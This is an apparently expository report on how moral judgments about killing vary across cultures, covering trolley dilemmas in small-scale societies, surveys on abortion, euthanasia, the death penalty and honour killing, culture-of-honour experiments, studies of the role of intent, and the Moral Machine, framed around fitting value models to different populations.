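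Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano attribute the Kogi's generally high acceptance to their view of themselves as the Elder Brothers of humankind, who must take care of nature and protect life. They did not report participants' own reasons, and the explanation does not easily account for their most striking result, since a guardian of all life should want to save five Westerners too. They also report that when everybody in the story was a Westerner, 85% of the men permitted the push, compared with 45% of the women. They suggest this is because Kogi men deal more with outsiders, but the difference between the sexes across the four versions was not statistically significant.

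Hearing four versions that differ only in who is Kogi probably made participants think more about group membership, and no Western group judged the mirror-image cases. The study shows that group membership affects judgments among the Kogi, but not that it affects them more than elsewhere. Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano cite research in which Americans were more willing to save members of their own social group than people they saw as outsiders, such as the homeless. The comparison with other societies rests instead on the level of the responses. The 75% in the all-Kogi version is well above the 51% for Footbridge in the 42 countries, which suggests a higher b if the two cases are similar enough to compare.

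### Why close ties can push answers either way

Before their fieldwork, Winking and Koster reviewed earlier research for evidence of how people in a small-scale society might respond. People with less education, lower economic status or more pressure to conform tend to be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while those who feel close to other people tend to be more willing. Living near subsistence might also make people more willing to choose between lives, as medical staff have to do in a disaster. Because these predictions conflicted, Winking and Koster made no firm forecast.

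The relational mobility explanation from the 42-country study predicts low acceptance of sacrifice in these societies, if Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano are right that low mobility is a main characteristic of small-scale societies. The Yali fit this prediction, but the Nicaraguan villagers and the Kogi don't. However, nobody measured relational mobility in any of these places.

Close ties may explain why the results diverge. They make the loss of five people heavier, because everyone knows the dead and has to bury them and raise their children. They also make it more dangerous to kill one person, because his relatives know who did it. Which effect matters more probably depends on local circumstances, such as how common revenge is. Revenge killings also happen among the Mayangna and Miskito, but Winking and Koster think they are less common than among the Yali. Only one participant, who was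 elderly, mentioned revenge. This participant said that a victim's family would try to kill the killer, but that the man in the story had still saved the five.

So a developer can't tell whether to raise or lower b just from knowing that the target population is a small-scale society. Data from one such society would be a bad substitute for data from another. A model fitted to the Nicaraguan village would predict the Yali's judgments less accurately than a model fitted to Americans would.

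### Comparing answers to different stories

These comparisons also depend on what the researchers asked. In Nicaragua, they asked participants first what they would do and then how good or bad the man's decision was. The Kogi judged whether pushing was permissible. Their 75% is 58 points above the Footbridge figure from *Many Labs 2*, where participants also judged permissibility, and 24 points above the figure from the Moral Machine, where participants said what the man should do. Given sampling error alone, the true Kogi figure could be between about 59% and 87%. The Kogi do seem more permissive than either comparison group, but it is unclear by how much.

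The Nicaraguan samples are small but include most of the village's adults, so they represent that village fairly well. They are much weaker evidence about other Mayangna and Miskito villages.

In Colombia and in the 2019 Nicaraguan study, someone who had not worked on the translation translated the stories back into Spanish. This can reveal wrong words, but not whether listeners accept the facts of the story. People in the Nicaraguan village asked many questions about these strange situations. To avoid steering them, the research assistant said that people "would die" or "would not die", never that anyone would be killed or saved. This neutral wording may have made pushing a man seem more like letting him die, and some of the cases were meant to test that difference.

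Even people who understand a story may add details to it. One Nicaraguan participant praised the man who pushed another into the path of the cattle, saying that the five would not have heard him scream. The dilemma does not mention shouting. The participant had thought of an obvious alternative to killing someone and then found a reason it would fail. A participant who thought shouting would work could reasonably condemn the push, but the researchers would record that answer as a refusal to sacrifice one person for five.

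Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, which criticizes another cross-cultural study, raises the more general objection that a rich enough account of each society would cast doubt on whether the numbers can be compared at all. That seems too pessimistic for the act–omission results, since each compares answers within one community and the Maya result held up across several stories. The objection is much more damaging to comparisons of levels between groups, which set one group's percentage for a falling tree against another's for a trolley.

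Some researchers start instead from dilemmas that people already recognise. In *Moral dilemmas among individuals from three indigenous groups in the Peruvian Amazon*, Frisancho, Delgado and Villalba worked with four people to identify dilemmas specific to those people's own cultures. Participants have less need to repair such cases, but people elsewhere may never face them, which makes answers harder to compare across societies.

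## Killing in revenge, for honour, at the end of life and as punishment

Trolley problems are about an unusual kind of killing, in which the victim has done nothing wrong and the killer wants to save other people. Societies disagree more openly about killing a condemned prisoner, a dying patient or a relative accused of adultery, and their views don't fit on one scale from strict to permissive. Most Swedes call abortion justifiable and hardly any Egyptians do, but Egyptians are about five times as likely as Swedes to call the death penalty justifiable.

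### A ban on murder with different exceptions

Brown's *Human Universals* lists "murder proscribed" among the features found in all known societies. University of Wisconsin Extension's *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement* (2015) distinguishes five meanings of "universal". It treats the taboo on homicide as a universal of culture rather than of behaviour, meaning that every society has the rule, although people everywhere sometimes break it.

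A single counterexample can refute a claim about all societies. Brown (1991) became interested in universals after betting a colleague that he could find a society that reversed each of several supposed sex differences. The rule against murder is harder to test this way, because "murder" usually means a killing that is wrong or unlawful. A society that let a man kill a thief, a rival clan's son or his own newborn child would still prohibit murder if it banned some other killings. A universal rule against murder may mean little more than that no society lets its members kill one another at will.

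Anthropologists have described societies in which parents may kill a newborn they can't feed, and others in which a man is expected to avenge his brother. It is hard to say how common either exception is, because an ethnographer who doesn't mention infanticide may never have asked about it.

Some exceptions existed in practice, regardless of the law. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues) cites a 1934 argument that in much of the American South it was impossible to convict a killer of murder if the victim had insulted him and he had warned the victim to retract the insult or be killed. Southerners who accepted such killings could still have agreed that murder is wrong. So a model that learns only that murder is wrong will be right in every target population but of little use, because people disagree about which killings are murder.

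### Four kinds of killing in 24 countries

The World Values Survey asks people to rate various actions on a scale from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified). It describes euthanasia as "terminating the life of the incurably sick". King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares answers from 24 countries, using data from 2017 to 2022, and counts answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable". Researchers have also used surveys like this to test how well language models predict moral views.

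| Country | Abortion | Euthanasia | Suicide | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Japan | 17% | 37% | 5% | 45% |
| United States | 24% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Germany | 29% | 55% | 18% | 7% |
| Sweden | 74% | 46% | 16% | 8% |

Egypt has the lowest figures for abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The highest are in Sweden for abortion, Germany for euthanasia and France for suicide (19%). Figures for the death penalty range from 4% in Greece to 47% in Iran.

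A difference in baseline permissiveness alone can't explain the answers in this table. On the scale of totals used earlier, Egypt is more than 5 below Sweden for abortion but about 2 above it for the death penalty. If a developer fitted a model to Swedish answers and then used Egyptian answers about abortion to correct for a general difference in strictness, the model's predictions of Egyptian answers about the death penalty would get worse. People in the two countries must give different weights to some features of these killings, or describe the killings differently. The victim's guilt is an obvious candidate for such a feature, but the survey doesn't vary it separately from the others.

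The 24 countries still share part of the ranking. In each of them, suicide is no more widely accepted than abortion or euthanasia, and in Nigeria all three figures are equal after rounding. The order of abortion and euthanasia varies, with abortion more widely accepted in Sweden and euthanasia in Japan.

Counting only answers of 8 to 10 also affects comparisons between countries. By that measure, the death penalty has more support in China (37%) than in the United States (30%). But if we count firm opponents, who answered 1 to 3, the United States looks more permissive, because they make up 39% of respondents in China and 27% in the United States. Americans more often chose the middle of the scale.

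Views can also change a lot within one country. In Britain, the share of people who called abortion justifiable rose from 14% in 1981 to 48% in 2022, and the share who said the same of euthanasia rose from 20% to 47%. But support for the death penalty fell from 32% in 2009 to 21% in 2022.

### How the question affects views on abortion

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a different question in early 2025. People said whether they personally found each of nine behaviours morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), the share who called "having an abortion" morally unacceptable ranged from 5% in Sweden to 93% in Indonesia. It was 11% in France, 73% in Brazil and 86% in Nigeria.

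*In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Pew interviewed people by phone in Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but in person in Africa, Latin America, India, Indonesia, Israel and Turkey. If people are more reluctant to defend abortion face to face than by phone, this difference in method would exaggerate the gap between the two groups of countries. It is unlikely to explain most of a gap as large as the one between Sweden and Indonesia, but it could matter when comparing countries with more similar results.

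American support for abortion varies greatly with the question. In 2017, 24% of Americans called abortion justifiable in the World Values Survey. In Pew's 2025 survey, 21% called it morally acceptable and another 31% said it was not a moral issue, so 52% did not condemn it. In a 2026 Pew poll reported in ABC News' *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026), 60% said it should be legal in all or most cases. Changes in opinion probably explain little of this variation, because support for legal abortion was already 61% in 2022. Many Americans seem to think that abortion is hard to justify but that the state should allow it.

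Developers who treat "not a moral issue" as approval also risk badly misrepresenting the people who gave that answer. In Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013), 38% of Egyptian Muslims said that euthanasia was not a moral issue, yet only 1% of Egyptians called it justifiable in the World Values Survey in 2018. Some of those who said it was not a moral issue may have meant that religious law had already settled the question.

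A general question about "having an abortion" can't show how much weight people give to the circumstances, which matter to many. *Support for legal status of abortion growing in Latin America* reports a 2021 Ipsos poll in which, on average across 27 countries, 46% of adults would permit abortion whenever a woman wants one and another 24% would permit it in certain circumstances, such as after rape. Even in Indonesia, where almost everyone calls abortion morally unacceptable, 41% supported legal abortion if the baby would have severe disabilities or health problems and 32% supported it after rape, according to Ipsos' *Global views on abortion*.

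### Honour killings of women and men

In an honour killing, relatives kill someone who they believe has brought shame on the family. Pew asked Muslims in 23 countries whether such killings are ever justified as punishment for sex before or outside marriage. It asked about women and men separately, so the answers show whether the sex of the accused affects people's judgments.

| Country | Never justified if a man is accused | Never justified if a woman is accused |
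|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 84% | 84% |
| Indonesia | 82% | 82% |
| Jordan | 81% | 34% |
| Egypt | 41% | 31% |
| Iraq | 33% | 22% |
| Afghanistan | 24% | 24% |

Jordanians reject the killing of accused men about as widely as Indonesians do, but only a third of them entirely reject the killing of accused women. The difference in Jordan is about 2.1 on the scale of totals. In Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Afghanistan, the sex of the accused seems to have a weight close to zero, even though Afghans are far more permissive about these killings overall. A developer who had only Indonesian answers would therefore not learn that the distinction matters in Jordan. The difference is reversed in Uzbekistan, where 60% reject the killing of women and 46% the killing of men.

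Muslims in Indonesia and Azerbaijan also show that strict views on one kind of killing are a poor guide to views on another. Nearly all Indonesian Muslims condemn abortion, and most reject honour killing completely. In Azerbaijan, just as many reject honour killing of women (82%), but only 23% call abortion morally wrong.

*Four-in-Ten Pakistanis say honor killing of women can be at least sometimes justified* (Sahgal and Townsend, 2014) reports that 30% of Pakistanis thought honour killings of women were often justified, 9% sometimes and 46% never. It appeared after relatives of Farzana Parveen, who was pregnant, stoned her to death in Lahore for marrying without the family's consent. But Pew had asked only about killings over premarital sex or adultery. Some people who accepted killing for adultery might have been appalled by a killing over a marriage, but the survey didn't measure how many.

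### Insults and violence in the southern United States

Attitudes to honour also vary within countries. Psychologists use the term "culture of honour" for a set of norms under which a man must answer insults, with violence if necessary, to keep his reputation. The usual theory of its origins, explained by Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024), is that men whose property was easy to steal needed a reputation for quick retaliation to deter thieves. Cohen and colleagues apply this theory to white Southerners in the United States, many of whose ancestors were herders from lawless parts of Britain who settled where law enforcement was weak.

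In survey data that Cohen and Nisbett analysed in 1994, southern white men were more likely than northern ones to agree that a man has the right to kill to defend his house, and to approve of punching a drunk stranger who bumps into a man and his wife. They were no more likely to endorse violence in general. White men in the South also had higher homicide rates than those in the North for killings that arose from arguments or conflicts, but not for killings committed during another felony, such as a robbery.

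Cohen and colleagues recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South for their experiments. In the first experiment, with 83 students, an assistant bumped into some of them in a corridor and called each one an "asshole". All the students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man repeatedly makes advances to another man's fiancée.

| Students | Violent ending after an insult | Violent ending without an insult |
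|---|---|---|
| Southern | 75% | 20% |
| Northern | 41% | 55% |

The insult made southerners much more likely to write that the fiancé injured or threatened his rival, but did not significantly affect northerners. Without an insult, only 20% of southerners wrote a violent ending, a smaller share than among northerners. So the regional difference is in how strongly people respond to an insult rather than in a general taste for violence. However, the contrast depends a good deal on that very low 20%, and each southern percentage comes from only about 20 students. Students who imagined a violent ending also did not necessarily judge the violence permissible.

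In other tasks in the same experiment, insulted southerners did not complete partial words more aggressively, see more anger in photographs of faces or imagine more violence in a neutral story. In a second experiment, with 173 students, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in the other groups. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in the others. Contrary to prediction, public insults did not have stronger effects than private ones.

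In one of the best-known results, from the first experiment, observers rated 65% of insulted northerners as more amused than angry, and 85% of insulted southerners as at least as angry as amused. The researchers' two later experiments did not reproduce this result, and their findings on emotion were weak and inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues suspect this was because participants had to chew gum and stay silent, but they admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards and advise caution until someone replicates the first result. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) criticises a textbook that uses the honour studies to teach research methods without teaching students to question the studies themselves. Because the samples were small, the hormone and story results also need independent replication before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

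Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from invented job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West replied with more understanding than those in the North. A model fitted to Americans as a whole would average over this difference and might describe neither region well.

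### Variation between and within countries

We can use national surveys to estimate how much of the disagreement about an act is within countries and how much is between them. Let p_g be the share of people in country g who accept the act, and p̄ the average of these shares. If each country counts equally, the total variance of the yes-or-no answers is p̄(1 − p̄). The variance of p_g is the between-country part, and the rest is disagreement among people in the same country. The between-country share would be 0% if every country had the same percentage of people accepting the act, and 100% if each country were unanimous but countries disagreed.

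By this method, differences between countries account for about 22% of the variance in the World Values Survey percentages for abortion across the 24 countries, 15% for euthanasia, 9% for the death penalty and 5% for suicide. They account for 26% in Pew's question about abortion, which covered 25 countries. Most of the variance therefore lies within countries. These figures are rough because they depend on which countries the surveys include and where the line between yes and no falls, and because careless answers count as variation within countries.

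Countries can still differ greatly when the share is modest, as the figures of 5% for Sweden and 93% for Indonesia show. A developer who wants to predict the majority view needs to know the country. Knowing things such as religion also helps to predict one user's view. The next table gives the percentage of each group who told Pew that abortion is morally unacceptable.

| Country | Christians | People with no religion |
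|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7% | 2% |
| Spain | 40% | 8% |
| United States | 59% | 23% |
| South Africa | 67% | 59% |
| Brazil | 75% | 66% |

In all five countries, Christians are stricter than non-religious people, but Brazilians with no religion are more likely to condemn abortion than American Christians are. So a model that learned the effect of religion from Americans would correctly predict that Christians are stricter than non-religious people in Brazil, but it would overestimate the difference.

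Views also differ by region and political party. In the World Values Survey, 49% of people in Scotland and 25% in Northern Ireland called abortion justifiable. Among British Conservative supporters, 32% called the death penalty justifiable, compared with 16% of Labour supporters, but the two groups had almost identical views on euthanasia.

### Beliefs about facts, law and religion

People who disagree about whether a killing is justified may share the same values but disagree about the facts. One person may support the death penalty because she thinks it deters murderers, and another may oppose it because he thinks courts often convict the innocent, even though both care equally about innocent lives. Researchers could test this by asking people to assume that the prisoner is certainly guilty and that executions deter nobody, and measuring how much disagreement remains.

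Differing beliefs about facts may also help explain the southern results, which some philosophers treat as evidence of a basic moral disagreement. Insulted southerners in the experiments were more likely than northerners to think that the insult had damaged their reputation for masculinity. They might be right, if people in the South do think less of a man who lets an insult pass. But the students came from well-off families and had no herds to protect, so the original reason for retaliating can't explain their reactions.

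The law may influence moral views as well as reflect them. Pew Research Center (2024) notes that abortion rules tend to be more restrictive in places where fewer people support legal abortion. Voters may have chosen those rules, or the rules may have led people to think abortion is wrong. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. If law shapes opinion, a model fitted before a change in the law may soon be out of date.

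Religion can affect both what people value and what they believe to be true. Pew's report on Muslims cites a saying attributed to Muhammad that a foetus has a soul within 120 days of gestation. Someone who believes the soul arrives only at the end of this period may regard a later abortion as killing a person and an earlier one as less serious. Her answer to a question about "having an abortion" then depends on which stage she imagines. Half of the Muslims in Azerbaijan said that it depends on the situation, although interviewers had not offered that answer.

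Scripture is a poor guide to views on honour killing. Pew notes that neither the Quran nor the sayings of Muhammad condone it, yet 60% of Muslims in Afghanistan and Iraq considered it at least sometimes justified when a woman was accused. In most countries, Muslims who prayed several times a day were as likely to reject honour killing as those who prayed less. Support for making Islamic law the law of the land was a better predictor in some places. In Albania, 34% of supporters and 74% of opponents said that honour killings of women are never justified. A developer who inferred these views from a country's main religion, or from how often a user prays, would often be wrong.

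## Whether intentions count, tested in ten societies

Some societies have punished accidental harm as severely as deliberate harm, which many Westerners would find strange. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, quote an account of the Nivkh, hunter-gatherers in eastern Siberia, whose clans had to avenge even completely accidental killings. The distinction between intended and accidental harm comes up far more often in daily life than the one between means and side effects, so a system that gives it the wrong weight will make more mistakes that people notice.

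In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested what they call the moral intent hypothesis, that people everywhere take someone's reasons for acting into account in most moral judgments, especially about harm. Psychologists had found much support for it in large industrialised societies, but nobody had tested it in small-scale societies outside the West.

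### Four wrongs with and without intent

The researchers interviewed people in eight small-scale societies, including Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, who live by fishing and gardening. For comparison, they interviewed people in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine. Each of the 322 participants heard four short stories, one each about a man striking someone, poisoning a well, taking another person's bag and eating a forbidden food.

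In one story the man acted on purpose, and in another he acted by accident, for instance by mistaking the bag for his own. The other two stories didn't mention his intention. One gave him a motive for the act, such as seeing expensive things in the bag, and the other gave him a reason to avoid it, such as seeing that the bag held nothing of value. Motives affected judgments about as much as stated intentions did, so Barrett and colleagues combined the intentional and motivated versions as "high intent" and the other two as "low intent".

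Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether the man should be punished or rewarded, and what other people would think of him. The three ratings were correlated, and the main analysis pools them.

Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a rating one step harsher by about 5. The natural logarithm of that multiplier, 1.62, corresponds to a weight in the formula for group judgments. The weight varied between societies with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the multiplier would be about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 in a society one above. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Yasawans and the Himba.

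The multiplier also varied with the type of wrong: 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. Earlier research in the West had also found that intentions matter less for violations of purity, such as eating forbidden food, than for harm. Societies disagreed most about intent in the theft story and least in the food story.

The result for food is hard to interpret, because people can ignore intent for opposite reasons. Clark Barrett later pointed out that participants in Los Angeles considered it neutral to eat dog meat, whether knowingly or not, while the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, considered it bad to eat snake meat in either case. If people see nothing wrong with an act, doing it on purpose doesn't make it worse. A developer who found that intent had a weight near zero in both places would still need to know how bad each group considers the act to predict what they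 think of the man who ate the meat.

### Which excuses people accept

In a second set of stories, one man hit another and had a possible excuse. He might be defending himself, or have to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire, which the researchers call necessity. In the other stories he had a history of mental illness, wrongly believed he was stopping a real fight, or believed it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up.

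Self-defence and necessity greatly reduced condemnation almost everywhere. The odds of a harsher rating were about 25 times as high in the other stories as in these two. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even considered self-defence praiseworthy. They also largely excused insanity and the mistaken belief about a fight, while Yasawans excused neither. No society treated the man's unusual moral beliefs as an excuse.

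Barrett and colleagues reject a strong version of the hypothesis, in which intentions play much the same role everywhere, but accept a weak version, in which reasons for acting play some role in every society. Their evidence for the weak version includes the excuses that Yasawans accepted. However, Yasawans excused the man in cases where a bystander could see the circumstances, such as a knife attack or a fire, without thinking about anybody's mind. A mistaken belief can't be seen in this way. Their answers may therefore be better evidence that they care about circumstances than that they care about intentions.

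These comparisons also involve few people. Curtin and colleagues report that no answers were collected from the Himba for the second set of stories, and that only 147 people in the other nine societies judged both the plain assault and the excused acts of self-defence or necessity. That is an average of about 16 per society.

### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study on the Cognition and Culture website. He doubts that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punish" mean nearly the same thing in ten languages, and he objects that the paper doesn't discuss how participants understood their task. The Yasawans gave similar, mild ratings to almost everything, including poisoning a well. Sperber suspects they thought the proper response was to point to the middle of the scale for every story.

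He also thinks the researchers neglected existing knowledge about the island. The theft in the study takes place among strangers, but Yasawans nearly all know one another, and they find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Yasawans may therefore have judged a different kind of theft from the one people in Los Angeles had in mind. Thom Scott-Phillips commented that the answers varied, which may or may not reflect variation in moral judgments.

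Clark Barrett conceded that some or all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories. But he argued that the answers did express moral judgments of some kind, because people who called an act very bad also said the man should be punished and would lose his good reputation. Experienced ethnographers at each site had helped write and translate the stories. He presented the paper as a careful record of variation that later work would have to explain.

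The study's design answers part of the objection. As in the Maya study of omissions, the comparison is within one society, so a word for "bad" that is slightly too mild should affect both versions of a story. But if people point to the middle of the scale every time, the comparison will miss any weight they give to intent. Ruling this out requires evidence that Yasawans use the scale to distinguish between stories.

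In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues gave similar stories to 151 Yasawans, 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 Canadians and Americans. They added failed attempts, in which a man means to do harm but causes none. On a scale from −2 to 2, Yasawans rated accidents 0.81 lower than stories with no violation, and intentional violations another 0.29 lower. The Yasawans were clearly not giving the same answer to every story, and they seem to give intent a small but nonzero weight.

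But the same study supports Sperber's point about interpretation. Asked whether the man in the accident stories had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans on average answered neither, while the other groups considered these acts much more accidental. A Yasawan who suspects that the man half meant to take the wrong bag may condemn him for that reason, while giving intent as much weight as anyone else does. The difference would then be in x, the description of the case. Curtin and colleagues quote a similar example. In some Igbo communities in Nigeria, an accidental killing carried the same penalty as murder because people did not consider it a mere accident. They believed that the killer must have offended the earth deity earlier.

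### Norms against guessing at other minds

Anthropologists have found what they call mental opacity norms in parts of the Pacific, where people consider it impossible or improper to say what somebody else is thinking. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes fieldwork among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, who almost never attributed a specific thought to another person in legal disputes and argued that only God could know why someone had committed an offence. Yasawa also has such norms, which may explain why intent counts for so little there.

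McNamara and colleagues chose their groups to test this explanation. Indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians both value family obligations and hierarchy, but only Indigenous Fijians have a norm against discussing what is in other people's minds. If valuing community were enough to make people give intent less weight, the two groups should judge similarly. But Yasawans, who are Indigenous Fijians, rated accidents 0.20 worse than failed attempts, while Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts 0.85 worse than accidents and North Americans rated them 0.50 worse. So valuing community doesn't explain the Yasawan pattern by itself, though the two Fijian groups also differ in religion and way of life.

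In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them before judging each story. Yasawans also did this for ancestor spirits. After listing thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and almost one point more deserving of punishment than after listing actions. Their ratings of accidents hardly changed, and neither task had a significant effect on the Canadians.

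McNamara and colleagues infer that Yasawans can readily use information about intentions but usually don't have it in mind when they judge. There are other possible explanations. Participants also said whether God could punish them for their thoughts, which may have reminded the Yasawans, all of them Protestants, that wicked thoughts deserve punishment. Or the Yasawans may have taken the questions as a sign that it was acceptable to talk about minds in this interview. The difference between Yasawans and Canadians in how they responded to the questions was statistically significant for badness but not for punishment.

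How much weight Yasawans give to intentions when judging failed attempts depends on what they discussed in the few minutes beforehand. This complicates value learning because the developer has to decide which conversation best represents the situations in which people will use the system.

### Kinship and the weight on intent

Curtin and colleagues propose a broader explanation based on how strongly family ties organise a society. They call this kinship intensity and measured it for the ten societies by averaging nine features, such as clans, cousin marriage and land owned by kin groups.

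Curtin and colleagues argue that ignoring intentions may help keep the peace. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Both clans may agree that he did it, but his relatives will be certain it was an accident and the victim's relatives will be certain it was murder. If no one is neutral enough to settle the question, a rule based only on the death may prevent a feud. They also suggest that people who live among kin can predict one another's behaviour from their obligations, and so gain less from working out what each person wants.

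A reanalysis of the 2016 answers showed that, as expected, intent mattered less in societies with higher kinship intensity. Averaged over the four wrongs, intent changed the severity of judgments by 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles and 1.80 in Storozhnitsa, where kinship intensity was lowest. The changes were 0.08 in Yasawa and 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Melanesia, the two societies where kinship intensity was highest. Schooling is an unlikely explanation, because Yasawans typically spend nine years in school yet gave intent less weight than the Hadza and Himba, who rarely attend for more than two or three.

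The gap between Yasawa and the Sursurunga shows that this relationship is loose. The statistical model lets overall strictness vary by society, but not the weight given to intent, so it probably makes the result look more certain than ten societies can justify. Curtin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that some other difference between the societies may explain the result.

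The researchers also searched accounts of 146 societies for strict liability, where a person who causes harm faces the same penalty whether or not they intended it. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 clearly had strict liability, mostly for deaths. It was somewhat more common where kinship was more intensive, but the estimate was too imprecise to support the theory.

Barrett and Saxe doubt that such findings show that whole societies are indifferent to intentions. They argue that many of these rules are meant to compensate victims, so a fixed payment for a death doesn't show that people blame an accidental killer as much as a murderer. The same people may also give intentions more weight for some wrongs than for others. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related, but they distinguish carefully between breaking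 a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose.

They support this with the 2016 data, where differences in how societies judged particular wrongs accounted for about twice as much variance as differences in the overall weight on intent. But that comparison is partly irrelevant, because a society can judge theft unusually harshly without treating intent differently. A more relevant measure is how much societies differed in the way their weight on intent changed from one wrong to another. This had an estimated variance of 0.23, close to the 0.26 for differences in the overall weight. Societies therefore seem to differ both in how much intent matters in general and in which wrongs it matters for.

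### Distance, time and the approval of authorities

Many of the same researchers also tested whether moral judgments depend on features that some psychologists expect people everywhere to ignore. Elliot Turiel developed the influential view that adults regard moral rules about harm and justice as binding at all times and places, whatever authorities say. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) argue in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* that evolution should have made people care more about wrongs committed nearby and recently, because condemning these does more to protect their own interests and reputation.

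The researchers asked 237 adults in five small-scale societies, Storozhnitsa and California about seven serious wrongs, including rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness. Participants rated each act, then rated it again as if a local authority had said it was "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened in a distant society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they happened long ago or in a distant society. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, with weaker trends in the same direction in the other three.

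People usually still considered the acts wrong, according to a summary on the ProSocial World website, and urban Americans were at least as sensitive to these features as people in several of the small-scale societies. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* later reported roughly equal effects in Seoul and Los Angeles. Piazza and Sousa disputed the interpretation of the original results, and Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) defended it in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*.

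The procedure may have exaggerated the effects, because people who hear the same question again with one new detail may assume that the detail should change their answer. Still, Yasawans were among those who changed their ratings, which is further evidence that they don't simply give one answer to every question. The direction of these effects seems to generalize across societies better than a large weight on intent does.

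### Errors from a large weight on intention

The ratings collected by McNamara and colleagues allow an estimate of the errors a model would make if it were fitted to North Americans and used to predict Yasawan judgments. The table gives the North American average minus the Yasawan average. A positive number means the model would be too lenient, and a negative number means it would be too harsh.

| Story | Error in badness | Error in punishment |
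|---|---|---|
| Intentional violation | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Accident | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Failed attempt | −0.33 | 0.09 |
| No violation | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The model would predict the badness of intentional violations almost perfectly, so a developer who tested it only on deliberate theft and assault might conclude that it transfers well. But it would rate accidents too leniently and failed attempts too harshly, and adjusting its overall strictness would not fix both errors. For punishment, lowering all the predictions by about 0.6 would remove most of the error in three rows but leave those for failed attempts about half a point too harsh.

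McNamara and colleagues warn that groups may use the scale differently, which makes the individual figures uncertain. But the two groups would still differ in how they rank accidents and failed attempts.

Suppose a Yasawan asks an assistant what to do after accidentally damaging a neighbour's boat. A model with a large weight on intention might advise him to explain that he didn't mean to, and predict that this will settle the matter, but his neighbour may care much more about the boat than about his intentions. If the developer set the weight to zero, the model would leave out the extra blame that Yasawans attach to deliberate harm. To estimate the weight, the developer would need Yasawan answers to matched stories about accidents and deliberate acts, for several kinds of wrong, and would need to ask whether the respondents believed the accidents were accidental.

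Even then, the assistant could offend by how it explains an accurate prediction. If it told the man that his neighbour was probably angry because he suspected malice, it would be speculating about another person's thoughts, which Yasawan norms discourage.

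## The Moral Machine and the models fitted to its answers

The Moral Machine website collected answers to trolley problems in 42 countries, but its main experiment was much larger. In it, visitors made 39.61 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Researchers have used these choices to compare countries, test language models, and fit models that could choose on the car's behalf. We can therefore compare what the fitted models assume about cultural differences with the actual differences.

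### Nine factors in each dilemma

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports choices by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of characters and spares another. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

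A session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is completely random. The other 12 test six factors twice each: whether the characters are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, for example, the software puts younger characters on one side and older characters of the same sex on the other. It also randomly varies three other factors in every dilemma: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The nine factors allow about 26 million different dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

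### Average marginal component effects

Two dilemmas about age reveal little about one visitor's values. But with randomized dilemmas and millions of visitors, Awad and colleagues can separate the effect of age from everything else. They measure it with the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over all the other attributes in the dilemmas.

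To compute the effect of each factor, Awad and colleagues turn each dilemma into two records, one for each group, and mark a record 1 if the visitor spared that group and 0 otherwise. The effect of age is then the share of younger groups that visitors spared minus the share of older groups they spared. Both kinds of group were equally likely to be in the car's path, for example, so the other factors should cancel out. The software showed some combinations more often than others, so the researchers weight the records to correct for this. They also leave out comparisons that make no sense. Passengers can't cross the road illegally, so the researchers compute the effect of obeying the law only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians.

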